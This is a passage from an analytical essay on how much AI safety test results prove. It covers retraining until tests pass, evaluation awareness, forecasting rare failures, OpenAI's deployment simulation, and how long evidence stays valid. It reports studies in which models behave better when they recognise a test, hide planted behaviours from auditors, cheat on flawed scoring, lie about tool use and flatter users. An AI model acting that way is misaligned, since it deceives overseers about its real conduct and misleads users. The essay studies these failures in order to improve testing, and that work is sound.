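| One prompt from a benchmark | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.9995 | 0.0007 |

The first three attacks have the same success rate against dangerous models, so they would look equally demanding if a developer reported only that rate. One failed attempt with the attack that best distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers to benchmark prompts, or slightly more than five failed attempts with the attack that works on nearly every model.

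Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and passes 95% of the acceptable ones. Then 20 dangerous models and 855 acceptable ones pass, so passing lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to 2.3% (20 in 875). Failing raises it to 64%, because 80 of the 125 models that fail are dangerous.

If the test still catches 80% of dangerous models but also fails 80% of acceptable ones, 20 dangerous and 180 acceptable models pass. Of those 200 models, 10% are dangerous, the same share as before the test, so the developer has rejected 800 models and learned nothing about the rest.

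Of the two rates, q0 is harder to estimate, because it requires models that are in fact acceptable, and showing this is the original problem. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q0, which gives a lower limit for the discrimination. The two harmless models in Treutlein and colleagues' audit are a start on such an estimate.

### Training until the tests pass

The calculation so far assumes that developers test only a finished model. In practice, they test many versions during training and use the results to decide what to change. If they keep changing the model until it passes, the released model will have passed whether or not it is safe.

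How much this matters depends on what the developer does after a model fails. If the developer abandons that model and starts again with an unrelated one, a pass still lowers the risk to 2.3% in the example, because the mix of safe and dangerous models among those that pass is the same as before.

The result is much worse if the developer tests ten versions from the same training run and releases one that passes. Suppose a dangerous run produces only dangerous versions, each with an independent 20% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is then 89%. An acceptable run is almost certain to produce a version that passes, so the risk that the released version is dangerous is 9.0%, hardly lower than the original 10%.

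Retraining can also teach a dangerous model to pass the test without making it safe. Suppose the developer retrains all 125 failed models until they pass, and that this makes half of the 80 dangerous ones acceptable, while the other 40 only learn to behave well on the test. All 1,000 models now pass, but 60 are dangerous, including the 20 that the test missed at the start. The risk has fallen from 10% to 6% only because retraining fixed 40 models. The final pass is no further evidence that a model is safe, because every model was certain to pass eventually.

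*AuditBench* shows on a small scale that a sign of a fault can become rarer while the fault remains. After the researchers trained their models not to confess to their planted behaviours, the models confessed far less often, but all of them still showed those behaviours more strongly than the original Llama did. A test based on confessions would have shown a large improvement.

Developers can recover some evidence with *held-out* tests, which they keep out of training and use only at the end. If a held-out test catches 80% of the 60 dangerous models and passes 95% of the 940 acceptable ones, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 6% to 1.3%. But if the held-out test resembles the tests that guided the training, the 40 patched models will tend to pass it too. If it caught only 30% of the dangerous models, a pass would lower that chance only to 4.5%.

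A held-out test also loses value once the developer changes a model because it failed, since the test has then become part of the training process. Testers can postpone this problem by inventing new attacks, but a developer who keeps changing the model until the testers run out of ideas is selecting for a model that passes the attacks those testers can think of. Records from earlier in training also help, because a model that learned to hide a fault would probably have shown it before it became good at hiding it.

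Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep held-out test sets under controlled access, and that developers report how much more often unfamiliar attacks succeed than familiar ones. A large difference would suggest that the model had learned the test. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on contamination and "Goodharting", the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimise for it.

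### Evaluation awareness

A model can also pass because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves better as a result. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests in a similar way, using software that detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran.

Models now commonly recognise evaluations. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of runs in a UK AISI test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's technical report from the same week, that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

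Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes it from the company's system card, along with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The two figures for Mythos 5.2 measure different things. UK AISI counted runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic examined the model's internal workings and counted conversations in which awareness of a test seemed to shape a substantive choice.

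Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that evaluation awareness also rose in Chinese models, from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months.

None of these rates measures how much safer the models acted because they suspected a test. Even Anthropic's stricter measure doesn't show whether their choices became better or worse, or by how much, and cheema criticises the company for leaving this out. Ideally, a model would notice every test and behave the same anyway, and Anthropic asks for this in its principles for Claude. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) test whether models sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory. They separately study how readily and how well the models tell a test from real use.

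Researchers can measure the effect by changing what a model believes about the test while keeping the task the same. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task containing a tempting shortcut that counted as cheating. Telling Fable 5.2 in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

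A drop of that size could easily turn a fail into a pass. A model that cheats 34% of the time has less than a 2% chance of completing ten independent runs without cheating, while one that cheats 7% of the time has a 48% chance. But peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single, rather obvious trap. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with flaws in its scoring.

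Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They found no significant change when they simply told agents that they were in an evaluation. Telling the agents its correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions. So a model that suspects a test may still fail it if it guesses wrongly what the testers are looking for. peralice added a line stating that the benchmark measured behaviour, which may have been enough of a hint.

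### What recognition does to the value of a pass

In the earlier example, 10% of models are dangerous and the test catches 80% of them. Suppose now that some dangerous models recognise the test and behave well until it ends, while acceptable models don't change their behaviour.

| Dangerous models that recognise the test and behave well | Detection probability | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 2.3% |
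| 50% | 40% | 6.6% |
| 90% | 8% | 9.7% |
| All | 0% | 10.5% |

If 90% of dangerous models recognise the test, it catches 80% of the remaining 10%, or 8% of all dangerous models. Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous, 92 dangerous and 855 acceptable ones pass, so a model that passes has a 92 in 947 (9.7%) chance of being dangerous. If every dangerous model recognises the test, a pass slightly raises the probability that a model is dangerous, because all the dangerous models pass while 5% of the acceptable ones fail through false alarms.

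These figures assume that recognition always leads to good behaviour. If 90% of dangerous models recognised the test but only a tenth of those changed their behaviour, the test would still catch about 73% of dangerous models, and a pass would lower the risk to 3.1%. We therefore can't judge from a 90% recognition rate alone whether a test is useful or nearly worthless.

Kaur points out that positive controls will overstate the detection rate if the planted models don't react to being tested and the real one does. In the example, a developer would measure a detection rate of 80% on the planted models and report a risk of 2.3%, when the actual risk was 9.7%. To avoid this, the developer needs planted models that recognise tests about as often as the model it wants to release.

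Repeating the test doesn't solve the problem either. If dangerous models had an independent 80% chance of failing each time, two passes would lower the risk to about 0.5%. But if the same dangerous models recognise the test each time, and acceptable models that passed once pass again, a second pass lowers the risk only from 9.7% to 9.6%, and no number of repetitions can bring it below 9.5%.

A different test can help much more, even if it is weaker on average. In *AuditBench*, the auditor using ordinary conversation found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. When the researchers instead gave it summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. It found the concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 audits, but found the deference in 41.

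If a model is equally likely to have either behaviour, and each audit succeeds independently at these rates, two audits by ordinary conversation would both miss the fault 27% of the time. Using one audit of each kind would reduce that to about 15%.

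## How well do pre-release tests predict behaviour after release?

A developer can check a pre-release forecast of a model's behaviour by counting how often the behaviour occurs after release. The forecast and the count often differ, because real use is larger and more varied than any test.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A test with no failures puts only a loose upper limit on the rate of rare failures, as the rule of three shows. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by measuring how close each query came to producing a failure.

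The *elicitation probability* of a query is the chance that a fresh answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that nearly always gets a harmless answer may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain a worse one. The method forecasts how bad the worst query will be:

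1. Take a sample of test queries, say 1,000, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note the share S of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to p.

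The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the line is nearly straight.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in a typical hundred has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, and the worst in a typical thousand has one of 1 in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −5 to −4, which is a factor of 0.8, and the forecast applies that factor again at each step:

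| Number of queries | Logarithm of p | Elicitation probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −3.2 | about 1 in 1,600 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −2.56 | about 1 in 360 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −2.05 | about 1 in 110 |

A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would probably see no failures. But if a million users each asked one query, at least one of them would ask a question that the model answers badly about once in every 110 tries.

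Jones and colleagues tried the method on queries that sought instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the score of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they give developers false confidence.

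The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some of the errors must have been very large. In absolute terms, the average errors were below two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which researchers can calculate from the model's word probabilities without sampling any answers, but a real attacker would accept any wording that worked. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

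These predictions assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues generated both in the same way and did not study what happens when the two differ. They point out that attackers may adjust their queries to the model. They also expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but they checked it only up to a thousandfold increase.

### Asking the same question many times

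The forecast needs an elicitation probability for each query, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, researchers sent each of 313 harmful requests to each of five small models 10,000 times, without trying to get round the models' refusals. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but over 10,000 samples the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The figure for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Taking more samples could also change which of two models looked safer.

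Sampling on this scale is expensive, so the researchers used a shortcut called *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and gave each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability of the answer from the original model / probability of the answer from the unsafe version

Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to write each of those 100. The estimate for the original model is then 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need thousands of answers to find one failure at that rate. This method requires access to the model's weights, which outside evaluators often lack.

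The same work also shows that rewording a question can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B had about one chance in eight million of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. One of 25 harmless-looking rewordings raised that chance to 28%. Testing one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will answer users who ask the same thing in their own words.

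Testing many wordings gave better predictions. Results on 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst result among the other 70% well. But the researchers split the rewordings at random, so most of the requests they held back closely resembled some in the test set. New users may make requests unlike any that were tested.

Testers need more samples per prompt to find the prompts that can fail than to estimate the average failure rate. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B 5,694 safety prompts five times each, and in a separate run 150 times each. The average failure rate was nearly the same in both runs, 7.50% and 7.54%, because five samples of every prompt already produce over 28,000 answers. But about twice as many prompts failed at least once in the longer run, 1,554 compared with 771. Of the prompts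 that never failed in the five-sample run, 16% failed in the longer one. For a second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the share was 3.8%.

Part of this may be scoring error. When one of the two researchers scored 200 answers by hand, the automatic judge agreed on 80% of them. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, then 14% of prompts that only got safe answers would still show at least one "failure" in 150 samples. The much lower share for Gemma suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, though they could still account for some of the new failures.

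The hidden failures were also partly predictable. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the five-sample results to rank the prompts that had shown no failures by how likely they were to fail. For Qwen, the top tenth of the ranking contained about a quarter of the hidden failures. Choosing the prompts closest in meaning to ones that had already failed worked almost as well. Testers who can run only a limited number of tests should therefore run more of them on prompts similar to those that have already failed.

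Comparisons between models can depend heavily on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) sampled 100 answers to each of 90 prompts. Gemma's failure rate was about four times that of the smaller gpt-oss model when only harmful answers counted, and 11 times when answers to prompts the model should have refused also counted. When gibberish was included as well, the ratio fell to 2.5. A forecast of a model's failure rate can be checked only if the developer uses the same definition of failure before and after release.

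### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI has made such a comparison using ordinary conversations instead of prompts that somebody wrote or picked for their difficulty. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
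2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another AI model, the grader, count each known kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

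The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others are kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool.

The main trial used GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release, but then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, when the model was already in use. They first looked at the outcomes on 21 April, so they made the final forecasts without knowing the results. For the earlier models, they reconstructed what the simulation would have predicted.

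#### Predicting the direction of change

In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7.

The evidence for this gap is weaker than it appears from the totals, because the two methods differed in only five of the 13 cases, and only four of the 13 come from GPT-5.4, the release with blind forecasts. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change that much. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

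Three of the five differences concern extremism. Every model had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on the difficult extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. In real use, the rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 answers between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Rates this low are based on few cases, but a test on which every model scores 0.0% can't detect a rise or a fall.

#### Predicting the rate

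OpenAI's research summary *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. However, many rates hardly change between models, so even a forecast of no change can be quite accurate. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a forecast of no change for GPT-5.4. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better.

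It did better where something had actually changed. Among rates that moved by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in 8 of 11 categories, while among the steadier ones it was closer in only 3 of 9. The table gives some of its best and worst forecasts, as cases per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
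| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, but it badly underestimated *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that this behaviour had nearly disappeared, but the actual rate was 21 times the predicted rate and three times the previous one.

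The researchers found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they had used for comparison, both of which had made the simulation look better than it was. After the corrections, the simulation still predicted rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did in six of the nine categories that both methods covered. Because the researchers made the corrections after seeing the results, they don't treat this as a confirmed finding.

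#### Where the errors came from

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to find the source of the errors. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so any difference had to come from the replay. The replay was the main source of the largest errors. The researchers suspect the problem was the software that generated the answers, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this.

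Changes in what users asked for mattered less. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging because a developer can improve the replay but can't control what users ask for. These changes may matter more for a model with major new abilities, since people would probably start using it for different things.

The real rates also varied while a single model was in use, and for the typical category this variation was larger than the change from that model to the next. A forecast that is right for one fortnight after release may therefore be wrong for the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during these periods, which may explain some of the variation.

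The simulation also has to reveal faults that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that their automated search would have caught it before release. It was the only significant new kind of misconduct they knew of in ChatGPT in that period, so the evidence for the search comes from a single fault, and a fairly common one.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying conversations that are more likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimated rate for that choice. This would still miss a failure that depends on a new ability if none of the old conversations call for it. OpenAI therefore still recommends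 adversarial tests for rare and severe harms.

#### Simulating agents

Replaying a chat is fairly easy, but replaying an agent's session is harder because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and had another model simulate the tools' responses.

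The researchers measured realism by showing a third model, GPT-5.4, a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asking which was real. At first it mistook the simulation for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. This shows that the simulated sessions look real to GPT-5.4, which is weaker evidence than a forecast that later proves correct.

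### Recognising a simulated conversation

A test gives weaker evidence if the model behaves better when it detects the test, so Williams and colleagues also measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise tests. They showed transcripts to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Separately, a monitor checked the model's reasoning during the task for mentions of an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct.

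| Source of the transcripts | Fresh copy identified a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for exploiting flawed scoring | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% |

The fresh copy recognised 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each traditional evaluation in the study as tests. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real use for a test, the user was often informally testing the model or doing homework.

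These figures are good evidence that replayed conversations seem natural to GPT-5.2. They are weaker evidence that recognition distorts the results of traditional tests, because a model can recognise a test when asked without having thought about it during the task. In the programming test, the fresh copy recognised every transcript as a test, but the tested model's reasoning never mentioned an alignment test.

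Few natural conversations with ChatGPT give the model a chance to sabotage a safety experiment. A developer who wants to know what it would do then still has to stage the situation, and the model may notice that it is staged.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested what outsiders could do by repeating the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat simulation correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

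In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that forecasts from old chats were much less accurate for the six categories most connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. Two-thirds of the chats contained at most two messages from the user, so they hardly resemble a long session with an agent. Hiding the models' private reasoning from the grader, as an outside auditor would usually have to, made the forecasts only slightly worse on average.

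Sheahan and Carroll also used the public chats to rank models from four companies by how often a judge found anything wrong. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, the automated tool that stages high-stakes situations, the two rankings agreed almost perfectly. The researchers don't know whether this is because ordinary chats predict behaviour in a crisis or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults such as overcompliance and made-up facts. The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured OpenAI's models.

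### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

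The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that the update's offline evaluations, including those that tested behaviour, "generally looked good". OpenAI had also run A/B tests, which give two versions to different groups of users and compare the results, and the small group with the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the expert testers.

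Winning the A/B tests may have been evidence of sycophancy, because a model that tries too hard to please is probably more likely than an ordinary model to win a test of whether users like it. Suppose 10% of updates are too sycophantic, and that 90% of those win their A/B test, compared with 60% of the others. A win would then raise the probability that an update is too sycophantic from 10% to about 14%. OpenAI has since promised more ways for users to test models before release, but this will help catch sycophancy only if the tests measure more than whether users enjoyed the answers.

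The expert testers' doubts were probably better evidence, but it is hard to tell how much better without knowing how often such testers have doubts about harmless updates. A deployment simulation might have caught the change, since it would have produced thousands of ordinary answers for a grader to inspect, but such simulations have a mixed record on similar faults. The one for GPT-5.4 predicted a slight fall in emotional reliance, one of the tracked categories closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o, while the real rate more than doubled.

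### Matching the conditions of use

OpenAI's forecasts cover only part of its models' use. The ChatGPT simulation left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and all use through ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex or other companies' software. If the excluded part made up half of all use and had three times the failure rate of the rest, the overall rate would be double the forecast, even if the forecast was exactly right for the conversations it covered.

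People who assess self-driving cars face the same problem whenever the weather or the route changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) describes a car with a clean record from autumn and winter that will now drive in spring and summer. The assessor states a probability, φ, that the car is at least as safe in the new season as in the old one. Evidence that dangerous situations are rarer in summer would support a high φ. Conservative Bayesian inference then combines φ with the clean records from both seasons to find the lowest confidence in the car's summer safety that is consistent with them.

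Suppose that after the winter's driving, an assessor is 95% sure that the car's failure rate in winter is below the target, and 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous (φ = 90%). In the worst case, the 5% and the 10% of doubt don't overlap, so the assessor can be only 85% sure that the car meets the target in summer. If more winters without failures left φ at 90%, they could never raise this minimum above 90%.

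A log that doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers adds to the problem. Salako and Muhammad found that the missing distinction makes no difference to the assessor while the record is clean, but can matter a great deal after a single failure. In one example, a monitor makes one mistake after about 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who takes the type of mistake into account may need around 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain the original confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores the type.

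Under weaker assumptions, no number of further successes is enough to restore the assessor's confidence after a mistake. That confidence may have depended on a belief that one type of mistake was practically impossible, and a single mistake of that type disproves the belief. Salako and Muhammad add that their results apply only between major changes to the software or its surroundings. They also warn that even an unreliable monitor can have a clean record after a long period of easy conditions.

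OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 show how a total can hide a bad forecast for a single category. Across all 20 categories, the predicted rates add up to about 1,222 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rates to about 1,444. The predicted total was therefore only 15% too low, even though the forecast underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold.

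## How long does a pass stay valid, and when should the test be repeated?

A pass is evidence about a system on the day of the test. Whether it still supports confidence a year later depends partly on how the hazard rate changes over time.

### Constant, falling and rising hazard rates

Suppose an engineer buys three kinds of pump, each with a 61% chance of lasting ten years. The chance of lasting t years is exp(−H), where H is the total hazard over those years. For the three kinds, H is 0.158√t, 0.05t and 0.005t². The table gives the chance that a pump still running at the start of a year fails during that year.

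| Hazard rate | First year | Eleventh year | Twenty-first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 14.6% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Constant | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Rising | 0.5% | 10.0% | 18.5% |

If the hazard falls with age, a pump that has run for ten years is much less likely to fail in the coming year than a new one. If it is constant, the pump's age makes no difference. If it rises, the ten-year-old pump is about twenty times as likely to fail in the coming year as it was in its first.

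The hazard can also fall without the system getting any stronger. Suppose half the systems on sale have a fault that makes them fail about once a year, while the other half fail about once a century. A buyer who can't tell them apart faces an average hazard of 0.505 failures a year. After three years without a failure, the chance that the buyer's system has the fault is 4.9%, and the average hazard is 0.058 failures a year. The system hasn't changed, but the buyer has learned which kind it probably is. Uneventful use of an AI model is reassuring mostly for this reason, and only while the model, its surroundings and its users stay much the same.

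### A bridge that needs a heavier test after ten years

De Vries's 10-metre slab bridge is an example of a pass that wears out. Here de Vries assumes that builders completed it in 1960 and uses a detailed model of its strength instead of a vague prior. For each year, he calculates the chance that the bridge fails, given that it survived all the earlier years:

P(failure in year i, given survival so far) = [P(failure by the end of year i) − P(failure before year i)] / [1 − P(failure before year i)]

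For example, if 2.00% of such bridges fail before 2020 and 2.01% fail by the end of 2020, the probability that a surviving bridge fails during 2020 is 0.01% divided by 98%, or about 1 in 9,800.

With steady traffic and no decay, the bridge's calculated reliability gradually rises, because each year of traffic it survives is further evidence of its strength. De Vries then adds traffic growth and decay. The load from the year's heaviest traffic starts at 78% of its 2015 level in 1960 and rises by 0.4 percentage points a year. After about 20 years, the bridge starts to lose about 0.25% of its original strength a year. He chose these values so that the reliability index would be too low around 2020, so the dates illustrate the method and aren't findings about real bridges.

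In 2020 engineers test the bridge with a load that produces a bending moment of 1,800 kilonewton-metres. The index drops sharply for that year, because the test itself might break the bridge. Once the bridge has survived, the index rises above the required value of 4 and stays there for ten years. By 2030 the bridge needs another test, at 2,000 kilonewton-metres, which keeps the index high enough until 2040.

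De Vries's average values give a rough idea of why the first pass expires. Between 2020 and 2030, the bridge loses a little under 3% of its remaining strength. But it needs about 820 kilonewton-metres of that strength to carry its own weight and road surface, so its proven traffic capacity falls by about 4%, from 1,800 to roughly 1,730. Over the same decade, the load from the heaviest traffic grows by about 4%. The ratio of proven capacity to traffic load therefore falls by nearly 8%, and the rate of decay is uncertain.

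The engineers could have applied 2,000 kilonewton-metres in 2020 and skipped the second test. De Vries notes that this would also have shown that the bridge was reliable enough until 2040, but with a greater risk of breaking it during the test. A pass under a heavier load stays valid for longer, but an owner who plans to demolish the bridge in 2028 has no reason to take the extra risk.

### What changes around fixed weights

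A model's pass expires because people change the system or because the world around it changes. Srivastava and Sah (2026) argue in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that evidence can become outdated even when a system stays technically the same. For instance, customers learn to game a chatbot, and insurance underwriters who have relied on a recommendation engine for ten years stop using the independent judgement that once helped them check it. Their argument is conceptual, but other recent work has measured some of the changes.

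Fine-tuning a model for one purpose may change how it behaves elsewhere. In *emergent misalignment*, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples starts to misbehave on other subjects too. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the closer a test prompt was to the training examples in the original model's internal representation, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that the closer of any two prompts always drew the more harmful answers.

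Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning causes broad but uneven misalignment. They could predict a model's detailed scores after fine-tuning from its internal activity on the test prompts beforehand. Together, these results suggest that owners should retest a fine-tuned model most heavily on subjects close to the new training data, but should test other subjects too. Li and colleagues used harmful training data, so ordinary fine-tuning may well do less damage.

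*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) provides the best record of a working system. It covers Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, about one batch a fortnight. They used a nine-part checklist that included latency and conversation structure, and also marked critical failures, most of which were serious mismatches between sound and picture.

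On 12 April the firm introduced a new voice model, a rewritten speech component and a heavily rewritten prompt. Zhang and Esposito compared the two batches before these changes with the two after, and found that the overall checklist score rose by 0.20 standard deviations but the rate of critical failures rose by 4.7 percentage points. A test that covered only the checklist would have recorded an improvement. The comparison uses four batches, and a fault in the recording software may explain some of the failures.

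The largest jump in the score was an improvement of 0.34 standard deviations in late May, seven weeks after the last logged change to the live system. Zhang and Esposito can't tell what caused it. Someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository, or the supplier may have updated a model without changing its name. The share of interviewees applying for software jobs had also risen, from 17% in March to 27% in May. A fall in the score as large as this jump would not have shown up in the firm's records either.

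The hazard rate of a deployed AI system is unlikely to follow one simple pattern over time. It tends to fall during uneventful use as developers fix common faults. An update can raise it suddenly, and it can rise gradually as attackers find new methods. Small risks from updates add up. If each monthly update has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is about 22%.

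### Setting the interval from a safety margin

Aircraft engineers use a method called *damage tolerance* to decide how often to look for cracks. They assume that the last inspection missed the largest crack it could plausibly have missed, and calculate how long this crack would take to reach the critical length at which the part breaks. They then divide by a safety factor:

inspection interval = time for the largest missed crack to become critical / safety factor

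The bridge inspectors from the earlier example find 90% of 80-millimetre cracks. Suppose cracks in a girder double in length every four years and become critical at 320 millimetres. If the inspectors miss an 80-millimetre crack, it will become critical in eight years, so with a safety factor of 2 they return after four. By then the crack is 160 millimetres long, and they have a 96% chance of finding it. If the two inspections are independent, the chance that both miss it is about 1 in 280.

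For AI capabilities, the equivalent of the remaining crack growth is the safety margin, the distance between the level at which a test raises an alarm and the level at which harm becomes possible. Suppose harm becomes possible at M times the alarm level, and capability doubles every D months. A model that scored just below the alarm level has log2(M) doublings to go, which take D × log2(M) months. The developer also needs time to respond after the alarm, so

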